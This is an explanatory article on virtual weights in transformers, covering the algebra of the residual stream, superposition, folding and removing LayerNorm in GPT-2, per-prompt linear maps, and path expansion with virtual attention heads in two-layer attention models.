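# Virtual weights: the implied connections between distant parts of a transformer

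## How layers communicate, and what a virtual weight is

A virtual weight is a number that measures the strength of the direct connection between two parts of a transformer that share no weight of their own. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and every later layer reads its input from that total, so an early layer can pass information directly to a late one. Multiplying the matrix that the earlier layer uses to add to the total by the matrix that the later layer uses to read from it gives a new matrix, whose entries are the virtual weights.

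*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) introduced the term "virtual weight". The paper came out of work at the AI company Anthropic on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the computation a trained network performs from its parameters, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Raw parameters are a poor starting point because an ordinary weight connects a unit of the network to one coordinate of the shared total, and that coordinate has no meaning of its own. A virtual weight is more useful because it connects one unit to another.

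### The parts of a transformer

GPT-3 and many later language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position predicts the next token from the current and earlier ones. It first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps for each position. The number of coordinates in the vector, called the stream's width, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

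After the embedding, attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, starting with an attention layer. GPT-3 has 96 of each. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final state of the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier position determines how much the first position attends to the second. The head averages the value vectors in these proportions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Textbooks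 usually describe stacking the averages from all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head and adding the heads' outputs gives the same result, so each head can be treated as a separate component with its own output.

MLP layers work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix to get back to the stream's width. The units in the middle are its neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron has a row of the input matrix, which determines what it responds to, and a column of the output matrix. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes that column as the vector the neuron writes into the residual stream.

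"Reading" and "writing" have a narrow sense here. To read is to multiply the stream by a matrix, and to write is to multiply by another matrix and add. No layer overwrites anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and each term in the sum is the output of one layer. The first layer's output is still a term of its own in the sum at the ninety-sixth. For this reason any component can influence any later one, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) draws the model as a graph with connections between components in non-adjacent layers.

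### The derivation

Take two components, the second somewhere after the first. Let $a$ be the vector of the first component's internal activations: for an MLP, the outputs of its neurons. The component adds $W_O a$ to the stream, where $W_O$ stands for its write weights. When the second component reads, the stream holds

$$x = W_O a + r,$$

with $r$ for everything else, namely the embedding and the outputs of all other components so far. The second component multiplies this by its read weights $W_I$:

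$$W_I x = W_I W_O\, a + W_I r.$$

The term $W_I W_O\, a$ is the part of the second component's input that comes directly from the first. The layers in between do not appear in it, because they can only add to $r$. The matrix $W_I W_O$ would be the same whether the two components were in adjacent layers or forty layers apart.

Entry $(i, j)$ of this matrix is the virtual weight from source $j$ in the earlier component to target $i$ in the later one. It is the dot product of the direction source $j$ writes and the direction target $i$ reads. If the entry is 0.5, one unit of activation in source $j$ raises the input of target $i$ by 0.5. A negative entry lowers the input, and an entry of zero means the two have no direct connection.

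An attention head has three sets of read weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier component connects to it in three ways. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) lists the products as $W_Q W_O$, $W_K W_O$ and $W_V W_O$. The first two affect where the head attends, and the third affects what it copies from there. Some newer MLPs also need more than one product. Llama 3's MLPs, for instance, are gated and have two input matrices, so each neuron reads the stream twice. The same multiplication applies to the embedding matrix, which only writes to the stream, and the unembedding matrix, which only reads from it.

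Tan and colleagues also specify that a virtual weight covers only the stretch of residual stream between a write and a read. Nonlinear steps, such as a neuron's activation function or the computation of attention, happen inside the components at either end.

### An example with a stream of two dimensions

Suppose that the stream has only two coordinates. An earlier layer contains two sources. Source 1 writes in the direction $(1, 0)$ and source 2 in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A later layer contains two targets, of which target 1 reads $(0.8, -0.6)$ and target 2 reads $(0, 1)$. With the write directions as columns and the read directions as rows,

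$$W_I W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is 0.8 times the identity matrix. Source 1 connects to target 1 and source 2 to target 2, with no connection across.

Each target picks up only one source, even though the write directions overlap, because it reads at a right angle to the write direction of the other source. The write directions have a dot product of 0.6, and both sources write to the first coordinate. If source 1 has an activation of 2 and source 2 an activation of 5, the stream holds $2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)$. The first coordinate mixes the two activations (it matches that of source 2 only by coincidence), and neither coordinate depends on source 1 alone. Target 1 still receives $0.8 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 4 = 1.6$, which is 0.8 times the activation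 of source 1, and target 2 receives 4, which is 0.8 times that of source 2.

Now rotate the stream by about 53 degrees, and with it every direction in which anything writes or reads.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 writes | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Source 2 writes | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) |
| Target 1 reads | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Target 2 reads | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
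| Stream for activations 2 and 5 | (5, 4) | (−0.2, 6.4) |
| Inputs to targets 1 and 2 | 1.6 and 4 | 1.6 and 4 |

Every coordinate has changed, but the targets receive the same values as before. In general, a rotation $R$ turns the write weights into $R W_O$ and the read weights into $W_I R^\top$. Since $R^\top R$ is the identity, the product is still $W_I W_O$. The first coordinate of the stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The neurons of an MLP do have one, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result.

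Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters. The model used a form of normalization that works the same way along any set of axes, which is not quite true of the standard form. They multiplied every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, about 3.02 before the change, rose on average by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, uses the same freedom to rotate a model's weights without changing its output.

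If the axes are arbitrary, large values should spread over many coordinates, but in trained transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This mismatch prompted the experiment. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had these unusually large values. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization and rounding errors as the cause and tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately and so depends on the existing axes. Training can therefore make particular coordinates stand out even though the architecture gives them no special role. Virtual weights are unaffected because they do not depend on the axes.

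### Why the stream is crowded

Each target in the example could read only one source because there were as many dimensions as sources. If we add a third source that writes $(0.6, -0.8)$, its direction is 1.2 times the first minus the second, so its virtual weights are $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ to target 1 and $-0.8$ to target 2. Target 1 now responds more strongly to source 3 than to source 1. No third target could read only source 3, because any direction that picks up nothing from sources 1 and 2 also picks up nothing from source 3.

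The rank of the product $W_I W_O$ is the number of independent signals that can pass through it, and it cannot exceed the stream's width, however many activations the earlier component has. The later component receives those activations only as a vector as wide as the stream, so two sets of activations that produce the same vector are indistinguishable from there on. For two MLP layers with 4,000 neurons each in a model of width 1,000, the product has 16 million entries and a rank of at most 1,000. The two matrices hold only 8 million numbers in total, so training cannot set each virtual weight independently of the rest. The limit is lower between two attention heads, because a head's own vectors are shorter than the stream's.

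The stream is a tighter constraint than a single pair of layers suggests, because all the layers share it. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. Everything the first half passes to the second has to go through the stream. They called an activation with fewer dimensions than the activations it connects a bottleneck activation, and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret.

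This argument is about the stream's capacity, not how much of it a trained model uses, and most pairs of neurons may have nothing to communicate. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, the token embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves some room for other information. They also saw hints that space is scarce. Some neurons write nearly the opposite of what they read, which would clear information out of the stream once later layers no longer use it.

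Superposition is the usual explanation for how a model could pass more signals through the stream than the stream has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of a certain name or the fact that a word is plural. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, with a larger component in that direction when the property is more strongly present. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, each active feature also looks like a faint presence of others, an effect called interference. Interference is tolerable if features are sparse,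 meaning that few are active at once, and if a nonlinear function can filter out small false signals.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. In one case the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more than two and let them overlap. Language models plausibly also have more features to represent than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that they represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

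Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one. But Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because researchers later found that they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

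When two features share dimensions in superposition, a target that reads one of them will usually also have a nonzero virtual weight from the other, whether or not that connection helps the model. Researchers call these interference weights.

### Why study the weights and not the stream

Elhage and colleagues gave the crowding as a major reason for working with virtual weights. The stream is a sum of many messages with different senders and receivers, and the sum alone does not show which part came from where. In the two-dimensional example, once there were three sources, countless combinations of activations could have produced the state $(5, 4)$. The product $W_I W_O$ isolates the connection between one sender and one receiver. When both are MLP layers, its rows and columns also correspond to neurons, so a single entry may be interpretable. Between attention heads, only the product as a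 whole is meaningful, and its single entries are as arbitrary as the stream's coordinates, because no nonlinear function acts on the separate numbers in a value vector.

Reading the weights does not undo superposition, however. A polysemantic neuron is still polysemantic at the end of a virtual weight, and the interference is now spread over the entries of a large matrix.

A virtual weight also does not give the full effect of one component on another. Suppose a layer between source 1 and target 1 reads what source 1 wrote and adds its exact negative to the stream. Target 1 then receives 0.8 times source 1's activation from source 1 and −0.8 times that activation from the intermediate layer. The total is zero, but the virtual weight is still 0.8.

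*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, makes this point about methods that add a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. If one adds a vector $v$ at some layer, the stream several layers later does not simply differ by $v$, because every layer in between has received a different input and responded to it nonlinearly. The note is responding to interpretability researchers, who often describe the stream as linear and take that as a reason to trust these methods. It adds that any network's state is a linear combination of its layers' outputs in the same trivial sense, even without residual connections, because the latest layer has a coefficient of one and all the earlier ones have zero.

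The first objection is right about total effects, but the derivation above covers only one term, with $r$ treated as given. The second objection helps show what the residual stream contributes. If the coefficients were zero for all but the latest layer, only adjacent layers would be directly connected, and a researcher could read that connection off the ordinary weights. In the residual stream, all those coefficients are one, so every earlier component has a direct linear path to every later one. The path is exactly linear only if nothing else acts on the stream between the write and the read, and most transformers apply a normalization step there.

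## Making a transformer linear enough to multiply its weights

In GPT-2, Llama 3 and most other language models, each component reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. Normalization, attention and the activation functions of MLP layers are all nonlinear. Normalization is the smallest obstacle to multiplying weights, because it changes only the overall strength of a connection. Attention is linear if we fix where each head attends, but the weights on either side of an activation function cannot be multiplied together.

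### Layer normalization

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, keeps the numbers that enter a component in a steady range, which stabilizes training. It takes the stream vector $x$ at one position, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its $d$ coordinates from each of them, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

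$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that everything here except the division is a fixed operation, the same for every input. Subtracting the mean turns $(1, 2, 6)$ into $(-2, -1, 3)$. This removes the part of the vector that points along $(1, 1, 1)$ and leaves the rest alone, so it is a projection, and one can carry it out by multiplying with the fixed matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. The gain is a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. A component with read weights $W_I$ therefore receives

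$$W_I\,\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, W_I \Gamma C\, x + W_I \beta.$$

Researchers replace $W_I$ with $\hat W_I = W_I \Gamma C$ and add $W_I\beta$ to the component's own bias. They call this folding, and it leaves the model's output unchanged. Virtual weights should be computed with the folded matrix, as $\hat W_I W_O$. If a coordinate has a gain of 3, whatever an earlier layer writes there counts three times as much as it does in the unfolded product. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 3, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, so there is less to fold, but the division remains.

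The division is harder to remove because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream vector, which includes contributions from every earlier component. One unit of activation in source $j$ adds $(\hat W_I W_O)_{ij}/\sigma$ to the input of target $i$, and $\sigma$ varies across prompts and positions.

The two-dimensional example shows the effect. In it, target 1 has a virtual weight of 0.8 from source 1 and zero from source 2. Suppose the later layer now applies RMSNorm with no gain, and source 1's activation stays at 2 while only source 2's varies.

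| Activation of source 2 | Stream | Root mean square | Input to target 1 | Input per unit of source 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 5 | (5, 4) | 4.53 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 10 | (8, 8) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The connection from source 1 loses more than four-fifths of its strength, even though its virtual weight is 0.8 in every row. Source 2 has no direct connection to target 1, but it still reduces target 1's input because it makes the stream vector longer, which increases the divisor.

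Some comparisons between virtual weights still hold on every prompt, because all the sources that a layer reads at one position share the same $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is positive. A source with twice the virtual weight of another to the same target contributes twice as much per unit of activation, and a negative weight always lowers the target's input.

Virtual weights to targets in different layers cannot be compared directly. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a target in layer 5 and of 1 to a target in layer 20. If $\sigma$ is 2 at layer 5 and 10 at layer 20, the source contributes 0.25 per unit to the earlier target and only 0.1 to the later one, and at another position the order may be reversed. Along a route through several components, the signal is divided by a separate $\sigma$ each time a component reads it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the main drawback of leaving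 the scale out is that one cannot easily compare the importance of combinations of heads from different layers.

The first attention layer is an exception. It reads a stream that holds only the token's embedding, at least in models that do not add position information to it. Each token in the vocabulary then has a fixed $\sigma$, and one can divide its embedding by that number in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did in their one-layer models. They also suggested training transformers with batch normalization, which uses a fixed mean and variance after training and so can be folded completely into the neighboring weights. But Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues noted in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) that batch normalization performs worse in language models because the statistics at inference differ from those in training.

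### Attention patterns

Write $A_{ij}$ for the proportion of its attention that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. These proportions make up the head's attention pattern. If $x_j$ is the normalized stream at position $j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

With the pattern held fixed, this is linear in what the head copies: doubling every $x_j$ doubles the output. The product $W_O W_V$, called the head's OV matrix, is the same for every prompt. One can therefore carry the multiplication on through the head. Take a neuron in an early MLP layer that writes at position $j$ and a neuron in a later one that reads at position $i$. Their connection through head $h$ is an entry of

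$$A_{ij}\; W_I\, (W^h_O W^h_V)\, W_O,$$

up to the normalization divisors at the two reads. As with normalization, a fixed matrix stands next to a number that depends on the prompt.

Elhage and colleagues compared this structure to a convolution, the operation in image-recognition networks that applies a separate set of weights for each relative position, such as "one pixel to the left". A transformer has one set of weights for each attention head instead. A head that always attends to the previous token reproduces an ordinary convolution exactly. Most heads attend to positions based on content, so the analogy is looser.

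The attention pattern is not linear in the stream. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions. The query and key both depend on the stream, so doubling the vectors that enter the head quadruples each score. If the scores for two positions are 1 and 0, the head splits its attention 73 to 27. After doubling, the scores are 4 and 0, and the split is 98 to 2.

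A virtual weight to a head's queries or keys therefore gives a contribution to the query or key vector, but the effect on the attention pattern depends on everything else in the scores. To avoid this problem, researchers often freeze the pattern by running the model on a prompt, recording $A$ and treating it as a constant. This explains what each head moved but not why it attended where it did.

### Activation functions

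The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother relative called GELU.

No single number describes the connection from a source to a later target through a ReLU neuron, because the source's effect depends on the neuron's other inputs. Suppose the source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to the neuron, and the neuron has a virtual weight of 2 to the target. Multiplying the two gives an indirect connection of strength 1, so a source activation of 4 should add 4 to the target's input. The source adds 2 to the neuron's input. If the neuron's other inputs sum to 1, its output rises from 1 to 3 and the target receives the expected 4. If they sum to −1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the target receives 2. If they sum to −3, the output stays at 0 and the target receives nothing.

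The multiplication must therefore stop at the neuron's input. The last MLP layer is easier to interpret because no activation function follows it. Elhage and colleagues noted that multiplying the unembedding matrix by this layer's write weights gives each neuron's effect on the logits, apart from the final normalization. For the layers below, one has to work out what each neuron responds to, how its inputs produce that response, and how later layers use its output.

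Researchers can also freeze the activation functions, though the resulting analysis applies only to a single prompt. Others replace the MLPs with transcoders, whose units are easier to interpret, or train models with bilinear MLPs, which have no activation function and multiply two linear functions of the residual stream.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

A trained model might not need LayerNorm, unlike attention and activation functions. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried removing it from the smallest GPT-2. Earlier measurements had shown that $\sigma$ varies little between runs of the model, except at the first token of a text and at the markers between documents. This suggested replacing $\sigma$ with its average over a few prompts. Once $\sigma$ is constant, all of LayerNorm can be folded into the weights.

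Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, and further training could not repair it. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalization in stages during fine-tuning, first from the inputs to the MLP layers, then from the queries and keys, then from the values, and finally from the unembedding. The values came after the queries and keys because they were more sensitive to the change. The first token and the document markers had a separate, larger constant until late in the process. The loss jumped after each removal, sometimes to about 20, and then recovered. A typical run took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

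The best model without LayerNorm reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a copy that Heimersheim fine-tuned on the same schedule with LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the loss was 2.900 without LayerNorm and 2.850 with it. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by about 0.05. That increase would matter in a commercial product, but it is small for a research model.

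Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. An early version worked on the smallest model but failed on larger ones, so they stabilized it with a training penalty for differences in $\sigma$ between positions. The table compares each model on OpenWebText with a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning and kept LayerNorm. The last column gives the increase in loss over the original GPT-2 on a filtered version of The Pile.

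| Model | Fine-tuning steps | GPU hours | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 1.5 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 3.5 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 8 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 26 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The largest model also had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused nearly all of this loss. They contained characters, such as tabs and form feeds, that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million. The final LayerNorm would have prevented such extreme logits, because it fixes the length of the stream's vector before applying the gain.

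*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a compromise, fading out all of GPT-2's internal LayerNorms while keeping the final one. The resulting losses are in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. This is enough for virtual weights between components, since only the logits still have a variable scale.

Baroni and colleagues also tested how removing LayerNorm helps interpretability. A common method, direct logit attribution, measures how much a head contributes to a particular token's score. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix and divides by the $\sigma$ recorded on that prompt. But deleting the head's output from the stream also changes $\sigma$. In the smallest GPT-2, attribution differed from the direct effect of deletion by 49 percent of the effect's average size. In the model without LayerNorm,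 the difference was zero, as follows from the algebra.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, though many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. Baroni and colleagues found errors of about the same size with and without LayerNorm on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Attention and activation functions presumably cause most of these errors, so removing LayerNorm makes direct connections exact without making the whole model much closer to linear.

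The virtual weights of these models apply to every prompt without a divisor that changes with the input, but the models differ somewhat from the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, the stream vector at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token fell from 55 to 45 percent. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in substituting the new models for the originals.

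They also found that some neurons rely on LayerNorm to adjust the model's confidence. These "confidence neurons", in GPT-2's last MLP layer, have large weights and push all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons should hardly matter, judging by their virtual weights to the logits. But they can lengthen the stream vector, which increases LayerNorm's divisor, as source 2 does in the table above. This makes the logits smaller and the prediction less confident. When Baroni and colleagues held three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations, the original model's loss rose, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, though they suspect that losing the neurons' effect explains only part of this.

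Heimersheim took the successful removal of LayerNorm as evidence that treating it as linear probably does not hide important behaviour. That seems fair for most of what GPT-2 does, given the small rise in loss, but the confidence neurons are a counterexample. No experiment of this kind has covered a model much larger or newer than GPT-2 XL.

### Linear on one prompt or on every prompt

Heimersheim replaced $\sigma$ with one constant for all prompts, which changed the model. Direct logit attribution also treats $\sigma$ as a constant, but researchers record its value separately for each prompt, so the output on that prompt stays the same. People describe both methods as linearizing LayerNorm, but they lead to different kinds of explanation.

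Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, later retitled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, took the per-prompt approach as far as it goes. In many current models, one can write each nonlinear operation as $A(x)\cdot x$, an input multiplied by something that depends on the input. For normalization, $A(x)$ is the division by $\sigma$, and for attention it is the pattern. The activation function Swish is $x$ times a sigmoid of $x$, so there the sigmoid plays this part. Golden ran a model on a prompt, held all these factors at the values they took, and multiplied out the rest. The result is one matrix for each input token, and the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding is the model's final vector:

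$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, each $J_i$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, the sum matched the model's output to within a relative error of $10^{-13}$. An ordinary derivative, with nothing held constant, was far less accurate.

The precision is less informative than it looks, because Golden replaced each factor with its value on that prompt, so the sum has to match if the code is right. Reproducing one output is also a weak requirement. For a single input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ does it perfectly and contains no information about how the model works. Golden's matrices come from the model's weights, but they depend on which factors one holds constant. A gated MLP multiplies two functions of the stream, and holding either one fixed gives the same output with a different matrix.

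The contents of the matrices provide better evidence. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden also computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, which then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These were pilot tests on a few prompts, but they suggest the matrices capture some of the content the model uses.

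This description does not carry over to other prompts. Golden had to recompute the matrices for every input and found that they differ greatly even between nearby inputs. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows why. On the input $(3, 1)$ its output is 2, and the per-input map is $(1, -1)$. On $(1, 3)$ its output is 0, and the per-input map is $(0, 0)$. Someone who saw only the second map would conclude that the neuron ignores its inputs. The weights $(1, -1)$ are the same in both cases, and together with the ReLU they give the right output for any input.

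The products $\hat W_I W_O$ are input-invariant descriptions, meaning that they hold for every prompt. A zero entry means that the source does not contribute directly to the target on any text, which no number of per-prompt maps could establish. The source may still affect the target through the divisor or through other components. The products don't show how often the source is active, how large $\sigma$ is when the source is active, or whether the target's input ever gets high enough for the contribution to matter.

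Per-input maps supply these missing numbers for one prompt. They include every divisor, so routes through different layers can also be compared for that prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used these maps to study FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images. They recorded the attention patterns and normalization divisors, replaced the MLPs with transcoders, and split the input of one target feature into exact contributions from earlier features, plus small error terms and a constant. To check the explanations, they changed the activations of particular features during image generation, and annotators judged the results without knowing which images had been altered.

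Mazur and colleagues write each contribution as the source feature's activation times a "virtual weight". Their virtual weight includes the recorded attention patterns and divisors, so it changes with the prompt, whereas Elhage and colleagues use the term for a product of weights alone.

In a full transformer, an input-invariant description has to be split into short stretches, each ending at a nonlinearity. Attention-only models have the longest stretches because they have no neurons. In these models, one can multiply the weights all the way from the input tokens to the logits, and only the attention patterns and normalization divisors vary with the prompt.

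## Expanding a two-layer attention model into paths

Elhage and colleagues tested their ideas on transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. A typical model had 12 heads per layer, each using 64-dimensional vectors, and a 768-dimensional residual stream, the same widths as in the smallest GPT-2. Leaving aside biases and the normalization divisors, they rewrote each model as a sum with one term for every route from the input tokens to the logits, a method they called path expansion. The virtual weights between heads appear in these terms.

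The simplest model has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, so its logits come from the single matrix $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Because the model sees only the current token, the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token.

### One layer

With one attention layer, the stream at position $i$ holds the token's embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Let $t_i$ be the vector that has a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $W^h_{OV} = W^h_O W^h_V$ be the OV matrix of head $h$. The logits at position $i$ are then

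$$W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\; t_j .$$

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It is the same product as in the model without layers, but in training it only has to learn the bigram statistics that the heads do not cover, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each of the other 12 terms belongs to one head. Its matrix $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the amount that attending fully to one token raises the logit of another.

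The head's attention pattern depends on a second matrix of the same size, the QK matrix $W^h_{QK} = (W^h_Q)^\top W^h_K$. The query and the key are both linear in the stream, so their dot product depends on $W^h_Q$ and $W^h_K$ only through this matrix. In the first layer the stream holds only embeddings, so the score between the tokens at positions $i$ and $j$ is $t_i^\top W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j$, apart from any contribution from their positions.

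Together, the two matrices describe patterns of three tokens (an earlier token, the current token and the next one), which Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams. If "keep" occurs earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head can attend to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". If the same head also handles "keep … at bay", it must also make errors, because one matrix determines which token it attends to and the other determines how that token affects the next-token logits. The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind by reading the weights.

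Elhage and colleagues also found that most heads mainly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where nothing about the algorithm is mysterious but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

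### Two layers and virtual attention heads

The heads of a second layer read a stream that already contains the outputs of the first. In shorthand, with $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the sums over the heads of each layer, the model is

$$W_U\,(1 + H_2)(1 + H_1)\,W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H_1 W_E + W_U H_2 W_E + W_U H_2 H_1 W_E .$$

With 12 heads per layer, the right-hand side contains one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through two heads, or 169 in total.

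The terms for two heads are new. Head $h_1$ moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and head $h_2$ moves it on from $j$ to $i$. Adding up all the intermediate positions multiplies the two attention patterns, so the term is

$$\sum_{k \le i} \left(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\right)_{ik}\; W_U\, W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}\, W_E\; t_k .$$

The term for a pair of heads has the same form as the term for an ordinary head, with $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ as its attention pattern and $W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}$ as its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore called the pair a virtual attention head. If $h_1$ always attends to the previous token and $h_2$ at position 9 gives 60 percent of its attention to position 8 and 40 percent to position 5, the virtual head at position 9 gives 60 percent to position 7 and 40 percent to position 4.

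Writing out the OV matrix of the virtual head shows where the virtual weights come in:

$$W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV} = W^{h_2}_O \left(W^{h_2}_V W^{h_1}_O\right) W^{h_1}_V .$$

The product in brackets is the 64 × 64 virtual weight matrix from the first head's output to the second head's values. If it is zero, the virtual head does nothing, regardless of the attention patterns. This kind of connection, in which a later head copies what an earlier one wrote, is called V-composition.

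Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads could be useful for small tasks. An ordinary head has only one attention pattern but can move 64 numbers, which is wasteful if the only information needed from an earlier pronoun is whether the text is in the first or third person. They also noticed that heads often attend to the previous token but not to the token two back, and speculated that virtual heads might attend to that token instead.

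### Counting paths and pairs

In each layer, a path can go through any one of the $H$ heads or bypass the layer, so a model with $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ paths. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

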